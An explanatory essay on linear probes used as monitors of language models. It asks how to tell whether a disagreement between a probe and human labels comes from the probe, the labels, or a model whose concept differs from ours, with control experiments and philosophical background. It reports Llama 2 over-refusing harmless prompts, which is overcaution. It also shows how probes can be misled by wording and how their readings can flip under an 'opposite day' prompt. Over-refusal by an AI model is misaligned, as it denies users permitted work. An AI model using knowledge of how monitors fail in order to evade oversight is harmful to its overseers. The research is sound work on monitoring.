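# Telling a broken probe from a model whose concept differs from ours

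## Probes, labels and the ways they can disagree

A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activity of a neural network and predicts whether some concept, such as "harmful" or "honest", applies to the input. Researchers use probes to learn what information a model carries at a given stage of its processing. People who oversee AI systems also use them as monitors, because a probe takes very little compute to run and can detect properties that do not appear in the model's output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to language-processing experiments in 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers to recover grammatical and semantic properties from numerical representations of words. Early users took a good result as a sign that the representation was high-quality, or that the information in it was "readable" or "extractable", often without defining those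 words.

A probe's builders test it by comparing its outputs with human labels for the same inputs. When the two disagree, the probe is often wrong, but the label may be wrong instead, or the model may sort inputs differently from people. In that last case, the probe may be reading the model correctly, and retraining it to match the labels would then improve its score but make its reading of the model less accurate.

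### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) built harmfulness probes for four open models whose lists ran from 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. Tsatsos averaged the lists over the last eight tokens of each prompt to represent the prompt as a single point, x.

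A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

S = w · x + w₀

Here w is the list of weights, w₀ is the constant and S is the probe score. The weights define a direction in activation space, and S depends only on how far x lies along it. Moving x at right angles to w doesn't change S, so the probe can't detect anything the model encodes at right angles to w.

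The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−S)). A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training uses examples with a human label Y, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The procedure adjusts w and w₀ to minimise the sum of −log p for every harmful example, −log(1 − p) for every harmless one, and a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising.

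The probe is trained only to match the human label, and nothing in that penalty depends on what the model does with its activations. Belinkov counts this as a main limitation of the method, because a successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property but not whether the property affects the model's outputs. A later survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adds that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or that the probe may have found a different feature that correlates with the property.

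A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can fit them by luck, so its builders test it on examples they held back. Tsatsos used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all with alarming vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts that mirror them. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running computer program, is paired with "kill a person". Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. A probe tested on words with double meanings had therefore never trained on prompts of that type, which makes this a harder test than holding back prompts at random.

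### Ranking and thresholds

The standard summary of such a test is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and −1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Tsatsos's probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest, and between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, another collection that mixes alarming but benign requests with openly toxic ones.

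AUROC concerns ranking alone. To flag anything, an operator must also pick a threshold, a score above which the probe's verdict is "harmful". Zero is the default for logistic regression, because there the estimated probability is one half. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, and lets more harmful ones through. (How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends heavily on how rare real harm is.)

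A threshold set on one dataset can work poorly on another. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which tended to score lower. A probe can therefore disagree with the labels on many prompts because its threshold is in the wrong place, even when it ranks the prompts tolerably well.

### A hundred disagreements and five explanations

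Suppose a team trains a harmfulness probe, sets a threshold and runs it on 1,000 new prompts that people have labelled. The probe agrees with the labels on 900 prompts and disagrees on 100. In some of those 100 cases, the probe flags a harmless prompt that sounds violent, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. This could be true for two reasons. The model itself may conflate harm with the appearance of harm, or it may distinguish them while the probe detects the appearance.

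To separate those possibilities, we need a third quantity besides the score S and the label Y. This is the tracked variable M, the property that the model represents and uses. We can't observe M directly, so we have to infer it from activations or behaviour. Each of the five explanations below amounts to a different account of how M relates to S and Y.

**The probe misreads the model.** The model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests just as people do, while the probe scores prompts along a direction that only partly matches that distinction. This is measurement error, where S differs from M. It can easily happen when violent words and harmful intent occur together in the training set, because a direction for violent wording then has nearly as low a training loss as a direction for harm. The disagreements should cluster near the threshold or among prompts with whatever surface feature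 went with the label in training, and many should shift to other prompts when someone trains another probe on different examples. The model should still respond normally to the disputed prompts, for instance by explaining how to stop the program.

**The human label is wrong or contested.** Annotators make mistakes, and experts disagree. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between expert labellers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the analysis of satellite images. A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging, distinguishes a label's accuracy from its construct validity, which is whether it targets the condition the software is supposed to detect. An expert's marks on an X-ray are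 a fair standard for a program meant to find dark patches, but a doubtful one for a program meant to detect disease. Harmfulness labels have the same problem, since XSTest's labels record what a well-calibrated model should refuse and OR-Bench's record the outcome of a moderation procedure, neither of which is quite the same as harm.

The labelling problem is worse for honesty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which a model plays a secret service agent and assures the President that some compromised documents are secure. The test's scoring rule counts this as dishonest. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro surrounded its assurance with stage directions about its ramrod posture, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a model writing what looks like fiction intends to deceive anyone. If labels are the problem, most disagreements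 should occur in cases where a second careful annotator would also hesitate, with a few simple labelling mistakes elsewhere. Relabelling should remove many of these disagreements, but not the one over the Python prompt, which no informed person would call harmful.

**The model shares the concept but has a fact wrong.** People label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false because they can check a map, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model may classify it differently. The clearest demonstrations use deliberately planted errors. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false facts, either in a prompt or by further training on synthetic documents that presupposed them. Probes trained on general knowledge then classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the corresponding correct statements as false, though attempts to plant the most egregious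 falsehoods often failed. The simplest reading is that the models' information changed but their concept of truth did not. A harmfulness probe would disagree with our labels in the same way if the model didn't know that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed. Such disagreements should cluster around the missing fact and whatever depends on it, and they should disappear once the model has the fact.

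**The model tracks a different concept.** In concept divergence, M differs systematically from the human concept in ways that ignorance and random slips don't explain. For example, a model might track "contains violent or criminal vocabulary", which coincides with harm on most prompts but not on the Python question. The disagreements should then follow a rule that someone can state in terms of the model's concept. They should also persist with a new probe, better labels and corrected facts, and the model's behaviour should tend to be consistent with them.

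Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions its developer supplied), fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. On prompts with an explicitly safe setting, such as killing someone in a video game, it fully refused 24 out of 25. They attribute this to over-sensitivity to particular words. A probe that flagged those prompts might therefore have been reading Llama 2's own concept fairly accurately. But the model mostly recognised the safe setting and still refused. A single network can carry both the human distinction and a cruder one, so refusals alone do not show which of the two a probe has found.

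Truth probes face a similar rival explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, a particular worry for statements that people of some past era believed, which are false but sound plausible. The researchers trained a separate probe to distinguish what people of an era believed from what they would have rejected, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which both probes read the same signal, but it does not rule out explanations based on likelihood in general.

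**The model has no single stable concept here.** In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for factual answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After that, the probe scored false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. An "ethics" direction flipped in the same way.

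Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had never measured factuality, and had instead found something closer to "the right way to behave at the moment", which would make this a case of a different concept. So they trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included. During a replayed conversation about machine consciousness, its readings held roughly steady for general science questions but reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (roughly, have subjective experiences). The results are consistent with a model that takes on a role the conversation suggests. If so, one could still posit a stable variable such as "true for the character I am playing", which makes it hard to distinguish an unstable concept from a different one.

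Smith and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that deception is a regularity in behaviour with no common internal cause, just as a chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it. A probe would then have nothing uniform to find. If the model's concept is unstable, the same prompt with the same label will fall on different sides of the probe's boundary depending on what came before it, and a probe fitted in one setting will fail or even invert in another.

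The hundred disagreements may have different causes. The one on the Python prompt may come from concept divergence, while the next one on the list may come from an annotator's typing error.

### What the disagreement rate can and cannot reveal

Let S, M and Y each take the value 1 or 0, where S is now the probe's verdict after thresholding. Let a be the share of prompts on which S differs from M, b the share on which M differs from Y, and c the share on which both happen. Because there are only two values, S equals Y whenever both differ from M. For example, if the model treats the Python prompt as harmful (M = 1), people call it harmless (Y = 0), and the probe misreads the model (S = 0), then the probe and the label agree.

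So S differs from Y exactly when one, and only one, of the two differences holds. The share with a misreading alone is a − c, and the share with a model–label difference alone is b − c. Adding them gives the disagreement rate:

d = a + b − 2c

The team in the example has measured only d = 0.10. Several different situations can produce that value. The situation in the last row of the table produces no disagreement.

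| Situation | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe misreads the model; the model matches the labels | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The probe reads the model perfectly; the model departs from the labels | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both errors occur, equally often and independently | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Both errors are common and mostly fall on the same prompts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
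| Both errors are common and always fall on the same prompts | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the probe's misreadings are independent of the model's departures from the labels, then c = ab. With a = b, the equation becomes 2a − 2a² = 0.10, whose smaller solution is a ≈ 0.053. Out of 1,000 prompts, the probe misreads about 53 and the model departs from the labels on about 53. About 3 prompts fall in both groups, which leaves about 50 disagreements of each kind.

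Because c cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, d is at least the difference between a and b. If the measured d is 0.10, then a and b differ by at most 0.10 and add up to at least 0.10, but either could still be large.

Training pushes probes towards the case in the last row. Wherever M and Y differ, a probe lowers its penalty by departing from M, provided the activations hold some other information that predicts the label. For example, a model might treat 150 harmless prompts as harmful because of their wording, while its activations also encode that the topic is computing, gardening or video games. Logistic regression can then put negative weights on those topics until the probe agrees with people on every prompt. The probe would be wrong about the model on all 150, and an overseer who used it to predict refusals would get those wrong too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*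 describes this as a systematic bias, in which the probe captures the researchers' labelling choices instead of the model's own representation.

Medical statisticians know this effect from comparing a new test with an imperfect older one. According to Foody, independent errors in the reference commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test that detects 80% of cases is compared with an older test that detects half of them. If the two tests miss patients independently, the comparison correctly gives 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. For a probe meant to read the model, M corresponds to the disease and the human label corresponds to the older test.

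Even exact values of a and b would not always identify the cause of a disagreement. A misreading probe is the only cause that contributes to a, but label errors, mistaken facts and concept divergence all contribute to b. If the model has no stable concept, M has no definite value, and neither do a and b. A larger sample would measure d more precisely but leave the same unknowns. Changing one thing at a time is more useful. Training a second probe on the same model changes S, which can alter a but not b, while relabelling the prompts changes Y, which can alter b but not a.

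## What would make a model's concept different from ours

Retraining the probe or relabelling the prompts can narrow down the source of a disagreement, but neither shows what M is. When we claim that a model tracks "harmful" rather than "contains violent vocabulary", we assume that something makes its internal state about one property and not the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about what that something is, mostly with people and animals in mind, but several of their arguments apply directly to probes.

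### Mistakes or a wider concept

An animal might have an internal state that becomes active when it sees a horse and also, on dark nights, when it sees a cow. The state may mean "horse", in which case the animal sometimes makes mistakes, or it may mean "horse, or cow on a dark night", in which case it never does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this puzzle well known as the disjunction problem, named for the "or" in the second meaning.

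The puzzle refutes the simplest theory of what internal states mean, which is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. As Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content*, this theory leaves no room for error. If a cow that looks like a horse can cause an animal's "horse" state, then cows are part of what the state means, and the animal has made no mistake.

Suppose a model has an internal state that becomes active for requests about poisoning a neighbour, and also for "How do I kill a Python process?" The state may mean "harmful", in which case the model has misclassified the Python prompt, or it may mean "harmful or violent-sounding", a concept that differs from ours and that the prompt does fit. A probe that read the state perfectly would give the same scores either way.

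Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's argument to neural networks and point out a further difficulty. Light reflected from a dog forms an image on the retina, which produces activity in the brain, so the brain activity correlates with retinal images as well as with dogs. A language model's only input is tokens, so whenever its activations correlate with harm, they also correlate with some pattern of wording. The activations could therefore always represent "worded like a harmful request" instead of "harmful".

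One popular solution is that a state means whatever evolution or learning preserved it for detecting, which is its function. If safety training shaped a state because it helped the model refuse harmful requests, then its activity on the Python prompt is a mistake. But functions can be ambiguous too. A frog snaps at flies, which look like small black dots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, natural selection may have favoured either a fly detector or a dot detector that happened to bring in flies. Likewise, if all the harmful requests in safety training sounded violent and none of the harmless ones did, training rewarded a harm detector and a violent-wording detector equally. This is an example of aliasing, in which two candidate labels agree on every training example.

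Fodor proposed a different test, based on what he called asymmetric dependence. Cows activate the horse state only because horses do, so if horses stopped activating it, cows would too. Horses would still activate it if cows stopped. For the harmfulness state, we would ask whether the Python prompt would still activate it if real threats no longer did. Boghossian objects that the test ends up relying on a possible situation in which only horses activate the state, a move Fodor had criticised in other theories. Even if the objection succeeds, we can still learn from Fodor's test that the team has to change something to tell the two interpretations apart, since both fit everything it has recorded.

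### Misapplying a shared concept

People can also misunderstand a concept and still have it. In a 1979 paper, *Individualism and the Mental*, the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who knows many ordinary things about arthritis but believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge held that the man had the ordinary concept of arthritis all along and a false belief about it. If he had been using a private concept that covered thighs, his belief would have been true.

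Burge then imagined the same man in a community whose doctors do use the word for ailments of the thigh. Nothing inside the man is different, but his belief is now true, because he has a different concept. Burge concluded that our concepts depend partly on the people around us.

This is another reason not to treat every odd verdict as a sign of an odd concept. A language model learned the word "harmful" from human writing, so its word may have the human meaning even when the model applies it badly. We could test this by correcting the model, as the doctor corrected the patient, for example by explaining that killing a process only stops a program. The model's agreement would be weak evidence, since chatbots often agree with whatever users tell them. The evidence would be better if the model also changed how it treated similar prompts that nobody had explained.

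However, a probe reads an internal state, and that state may not match the model's use of the word. A model could define "harmful" correctly while a cruder state triggered its refusals. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes wide content, which depends on the environment, from narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. The meaning that the man's word takes from his community is wide content. Narrow content is usually more useful for predicting what a model will refuse, and it is closer to what M stands for here.

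### Three criteria for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these debates into three testable criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

A probe can establish the information criterion. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

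I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected penalty on new examples can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low penalty guarantees a certain amount of information. If half the prompts are harmful, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected penalty of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about harm.

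But this is a weak condition. A state that tracked only violent vocabulary would still carry about 0.53 bits about harm if it matched the harm labels on 90% of prompts, with its mismatches split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts. The use criterion rules out information that the model ignores. Researchers test this by removing the information from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. This test may not separate harm from violent vocabulary either, since a model that relied on vocabulary might also get worse at refusing harmful requests.

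The misrepresentation criterion allows a representation to be wrong. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state means "verb" and is wrong in this case. If the state meant "verb, or noun that looks like one", applying it to "waltzes" would not be a mistake. For Harding, a representation is incorrect when it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks, which usually makes the model perform worse.

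What counts as worse depends on the task. Refusing the Python prompt is a failure if the task is to refuse what people consider harmful, and the state behind the refusal then looks like a misrepresentation. But if the task is to produce the responses that training rewarded, and training rewarded caution about violent words, the refusal is a success. Harding stipulates the task to avoid a further dispute about how models' states come to be about the world at all. But when a probe is disputed, the choice of task can settle in advance whether the model has made an error.

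Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that the misrepresentation criterion should be dropped. Harding includes it because correct representations should help to explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman replies that representations alone don't explain either. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine if they stay on them. Yetman's own conditions require a state to carry information the system can exploit and to play a causal role in robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.

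The maps show that we can't infer a bad representation from bad behaviour. A model might represent harm exactly as people do and still refuse too much, because later layers trigger a refusal at the slightest sign of risk. This could explain why Llama 2 mostly recognised the safe setting in XSTest's video-game prompts and refused them anyway. But we still need a standard of correctness. Yetman calls the highway map wrong about the other streets, which assumes that it is a map of those streets and could have been right. Anyone who says a model has misapplied the concept of harm makes the same kind of assumption, whether or not the possibility of error belongs in the definition of representation.

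### Four requirements for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a stricter standard for treating a state as a belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They write about states that mark statements as true or false, but much of what they say also applies to harm.

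Accuracy means the probe's readings should mostly be true on questions we expect the model to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well, and only true beliefs could do that. They don't require accuracy everywhere, because models are bound to be wrong about some things. If we did require it everywhere, we would reject any probe that faithfully read a model's false beliefs and prefer one that found the right answers by some other route. They compare this to learning a stranger's language, where we would start by assuming the stranger is right about whether it is raining but assume nothing about their views on monetary policy.

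They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model's developers could give it misleading evidence. They decided against this for ordinary models because reasonableness is much harder to check than truth, but said it might suit models trained on artificial data. The models in *Believe It or Not* are a good example, because a probe that correctly read their planted beliefs would fail an accuracy test on those topics.

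For a harmfulness probe, a fair accuracy test would include bread recipes and bomb threats, and would leave out cases over which informed people disagree. The Python prompt belongs in the test if the model can explain what killing a process does. If the probe still flags that prompt, we have some evidence that the probe isn't reading a human-like concept of harm. Passing the test would prove less. A test of a truth probe, for example, has to use settled facts, so "true" will coincide with properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein recall testing truth probes that other researchers had trained on statements without the word "not". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

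Coherence means that a probe's readings are consistent with each other. A probe that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and a rewording with the same meaning should get the same verdict. We can check this without knowing the right answer, which makes it useful for disputed cases. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe won't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. With the Python prompt, we could replace "kill" with "stop". If the probe's score falls sharply, either the probe or the model is responding to the word. If the model's behaviour changes too, the model is probably sensitive to the word; otherwise, we should suspect the probe. But coherence can't show that the model's concept is the same as ours, since a different concept, such as "believed by most Westerners", can also give fairly coherent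 answers.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model should work across subjects. A probe trained on violent crime should also work on fraud. If it doesn't, the model may represent different harms along different directions, and the probe is misreading the ones it wasn't trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity for truth, because other researchers found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth piecemeal, but we would then struggle to read its beliefs on a new subject.

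Use means much the same here as it does for Harding, but it is harder to test for beliefs. If an internal state represents a noun as plural, changing it to singular should change the verb that follows. We can't make such a simple prediction for a belief, because its effect depends on the rest of the model. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say very different things. With the Python prompt, we could lower the state we suspect represents harm and see whether a model that had refused now answers.

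A model with a different concept could easily meet three of these requirements. Its readings could be coherent, work across subjects and guide its behaviour, and still be wrong by our standards about one recognisable class of prompts. A model with a mistaken belief could show the same pattern, so the four requirements don't distinguish between the two cases.

### Interpretation with and without the internals

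The accuracy requirement grew out of an older debate about translation. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language, whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because both are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist can ask more questions, but the answers also need translating, and Quine argued that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers ever said or did.

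Donald Davidson responded that interpreters have to begin with charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly right. David Lewis let the interpreter use all the physical facts about a person, where Davidson had allowed only behaviour. Lewis's version of charity also permits mistakes, but only ones we would have made with the same evidence and training.

These two kinds of charity can give opposite answers about a model. Suppose the hundred disagreements from the earlier example are all harmless prompts that sound violent, and the model treats them all as harmful. The model is wrong a hundred times if its concept is "harmful", but never wrong if its concept is "harmful or violent-sounding", so an interpreter who tries to make the model right as often as possible will choose the wider concept. Lewis's interpreter would instead consider how the model was trained. Someone who had seen the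 word "kill" mostly in requests they were taught to refuse might well mistake a harmless use of it for a harmful one, so this interpreter could conclude that the model has the human concept and made an understandable mistake.

Chalmers extends Lewis's project to AI. The interpreter has to work out a network's goals and beliefs from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs, training history and relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system judges and wants. Most theories of mental content that could guide this work rely on what a state correlates with, what the system does with it, or both. Chalmers thinks theories based on correlation work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Harm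 is an abstract concept, so we should expect the same problems with it.

Access to a model's internals rules out some interpretations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a network trained on Othello, where a probe might have computed the board position from a stored list of moves even if the network never did. Researchers can test this by editing the activations and observing the network's moves. A model's internals might similarly show whether it has separate states for harm and for violent wording.

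Other interpretations would remain possible. "Harmful" and "what a careful annotator would call harmful" could match the same activations and lead to the same outputs on every prompt. No edit could separate them, because nothing inside the model would differ. Harding makes the related point that we can know exactly how every value in a network affects the next layer and still know very little about how the network handles properties such as grammatical number. Interpretations that depend on the environment would also remain possible, for the reason Burge gave.

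So access to the internals reduces the indeterminacy but does not remove it. An overseer can tolerate much of what remains, because interpretations that agree on every possible prompt lead to the same predictions. The more serious risk is interpretations that have agreed only on the prompts tested so far, which may differ on new ones.

### Whether there is anything to find

A sceptic could say the model never had a concept to interpret. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse interpretability research of reification, or treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. They draw on Stephen Jay Gould's history of IQ. Early psychologists used factor analysis, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few components, and took one component to be a real quantity called intelligence. But the method produces a component from any set of measurements, including those of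 oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that in human affairs everything correlates with everything.

The criticism applies well to probes. Logistic regression will return a direction for any set of labels, and with thousands of activation values to fit, that direction may score well. Calling it "the model's concept of harm" is not evidence that the model has such a concept. On this view, asking whether the model's concept differs from ours is only a question about names. Weatherby and colleagues also note that researchers at different laboratories disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them.

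The best reply is that we can run experiments on a network that early psychologists couldn't run on a mind. They had test scores but couldn't adjust someone's "general intelligence" to see what followed. Researchers can change a direction in a network and observe the output. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that if the output changes as expected, this is strong evidence that the network uses the representation. We wouldn't expect a statistical artefact to produce such changes. But a successful edit doesn't prove that we have named the direction correctly. A direction that controls refusals might represent harm, or only the decision to refuse.

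Prediction helps us name a model's concept. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A purely physical explanation would be different for each route, whereas "it wants the food and knows where the feeder is" covers them all. If one short definition predicts how a model treats requests across topics and phrasings, it captures something that a list of activations leaves out. If we have to keep adding exceptions to the definition, the sceptic is right about that concept. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this could happen with belief, and say that describing models as having beliefs would then not be very useful.

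### A working criterion

Prediction can also help us tell whether a model has a different concept or shares ours but misapplies it. We should conclude that its concept differs when an alternative definition predicts how the model treats new cases better than "the human concept plus errors" does. We have to write down the alternative before looking at the new cases. Otherwise a definition that lists the exceptions, such as "harmful, or one of these hundred prompts", would always fit better, even though it doesn't predict how the model will treat the next prompt.

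The new cases should be ones where the candidate concepts give different predictions. The table lists the predictions of the human concept and two rivals, ignoring occasional errors.

| Request | Human concept of harm | "Contains violent vocabulary" | "Harmful or violent-sounding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a neighbour | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| How to bake bread | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
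| How to kill a Python process | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| How to get a confused relative to sign over her house | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

Suppose the team writes 100 new prompts like the Python one, and the model treats 80 of them as harmful. We would expect about 5 if the model has the human concept and errs 5% of the time, and about 95 if it tracks violent vocabulary and errs equally often. The total −log p penalty, the same one used in probe training, is about 241 for the human concept and about 64 for violent vocabulary, so violent vocabulary predicts the model's behavior much better.

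A defender of the human concept could reply that the model makes mistakes on 80% of violent-sounding prompts. With that error rate, the human concept gets a penalty of about 50, which is lower than the rival's. But if we assume a 20% error rate for the rival, its penalty is also 50. The two then make identical predictions about these prompts, so the penalty can't distinguish them, as in the horse and cow example.

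To break the tie, the criterion has to limit errors to two kinds. Random slips should be about equally common whatever the wording, and mistakes that come from missing information should disappear when the model gets the information. The animal's mistake about the cow is of the second kind, since daylight would correct it. An 80% error rate on violent-sounding prompts is too lopsided to be random. If it falls when we explain what a Python process is, the model probably shared our concept and lacked a fact. If it stays at 80% in a model that can already explain this correctly, we should count it as concept divergence. Fodor wouldn't have accepted this as a solution to the disjunction problem, because it partly stipulates what an error is, but it does give an overseer a definite prediction to test.

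The verdicts in such a test need to come from the model's behaviour or another measurement that doesn't depend on the disputed probe. If they came from the probe, a rival definition that predicted them would show only what the probe tracks. Behaviour can mislead too, as the over-cautious model shows, so the rival definition should predict other responses as well as refusals, such as which requests the model describes as dangerous when asked to sort them. If no short definition predicts the disagreements and no added information removes them, the model may have no stable concept there.

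## Control experiments on the probe and the labels

Before testing rival definitions of a model's concept, a team needs to know that its probe detects something the model has learned and that its labels are sound. Many of the checks give the probe material it should learn little from, such as random labels or an untrained network, and measure how well it still scores.

### Random labels

A probe with enough weights can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun.

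They first gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag. They then relabelled all the sentences, so that a word kept its random tag wherever it occurred. Finally they trained a new probe of the same design on these labels, using the same activations. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so this probe could do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined

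selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

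The method needs adapting for harmfulness, because whole prompts rarely repeat and a random label for each one would give the probe nothing it could reuse. The team has to guess what shortcut the probe might take and assign random labels to match it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will yield a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were using more than position. For harmful prompts, the equivalent might be to shuffle labels within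 each topic.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, and the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity is therefore a warning that a probe could have memorised its task, not proof that it did.

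### What the words already reveal

A probe can also pass the random-label test and tell us little about the model, because the answer may be obvious from the wording. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that picks which of ten emotions a description conveys. Guessing gives 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, so there was no sign of memorisation. The real probe scored 63.6%, but a classifier that saw only word counts, and nothing from the model, scored 54.6%, just 9 points lower.

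*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. The text classifier should be strong, because a weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. Tsatsos tried classifiers based on single words, pairs of neighbouring words, short sequences of characters and prompt length, and used the best of them as the baseline.

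Harmfulness probes are an obvious case for this test. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that scored 99% to 100% on malicious prompts but only 18% to 37% on versions that kept the same patterns without the malice. The paper attributes this to trigger words and to the way people phrase instructions. However, text features don't always predict as well as activations. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes on safety classifiers to predict when a classifier's verdict would depart from its operator's policy. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while text features caught 7% to 56%. The gap was always at least 21 points. One possible reason the two papers' results differ is that a prompt's wording is a better guide to whether it is harmful than to whether a particular classifier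 will get it wrong.

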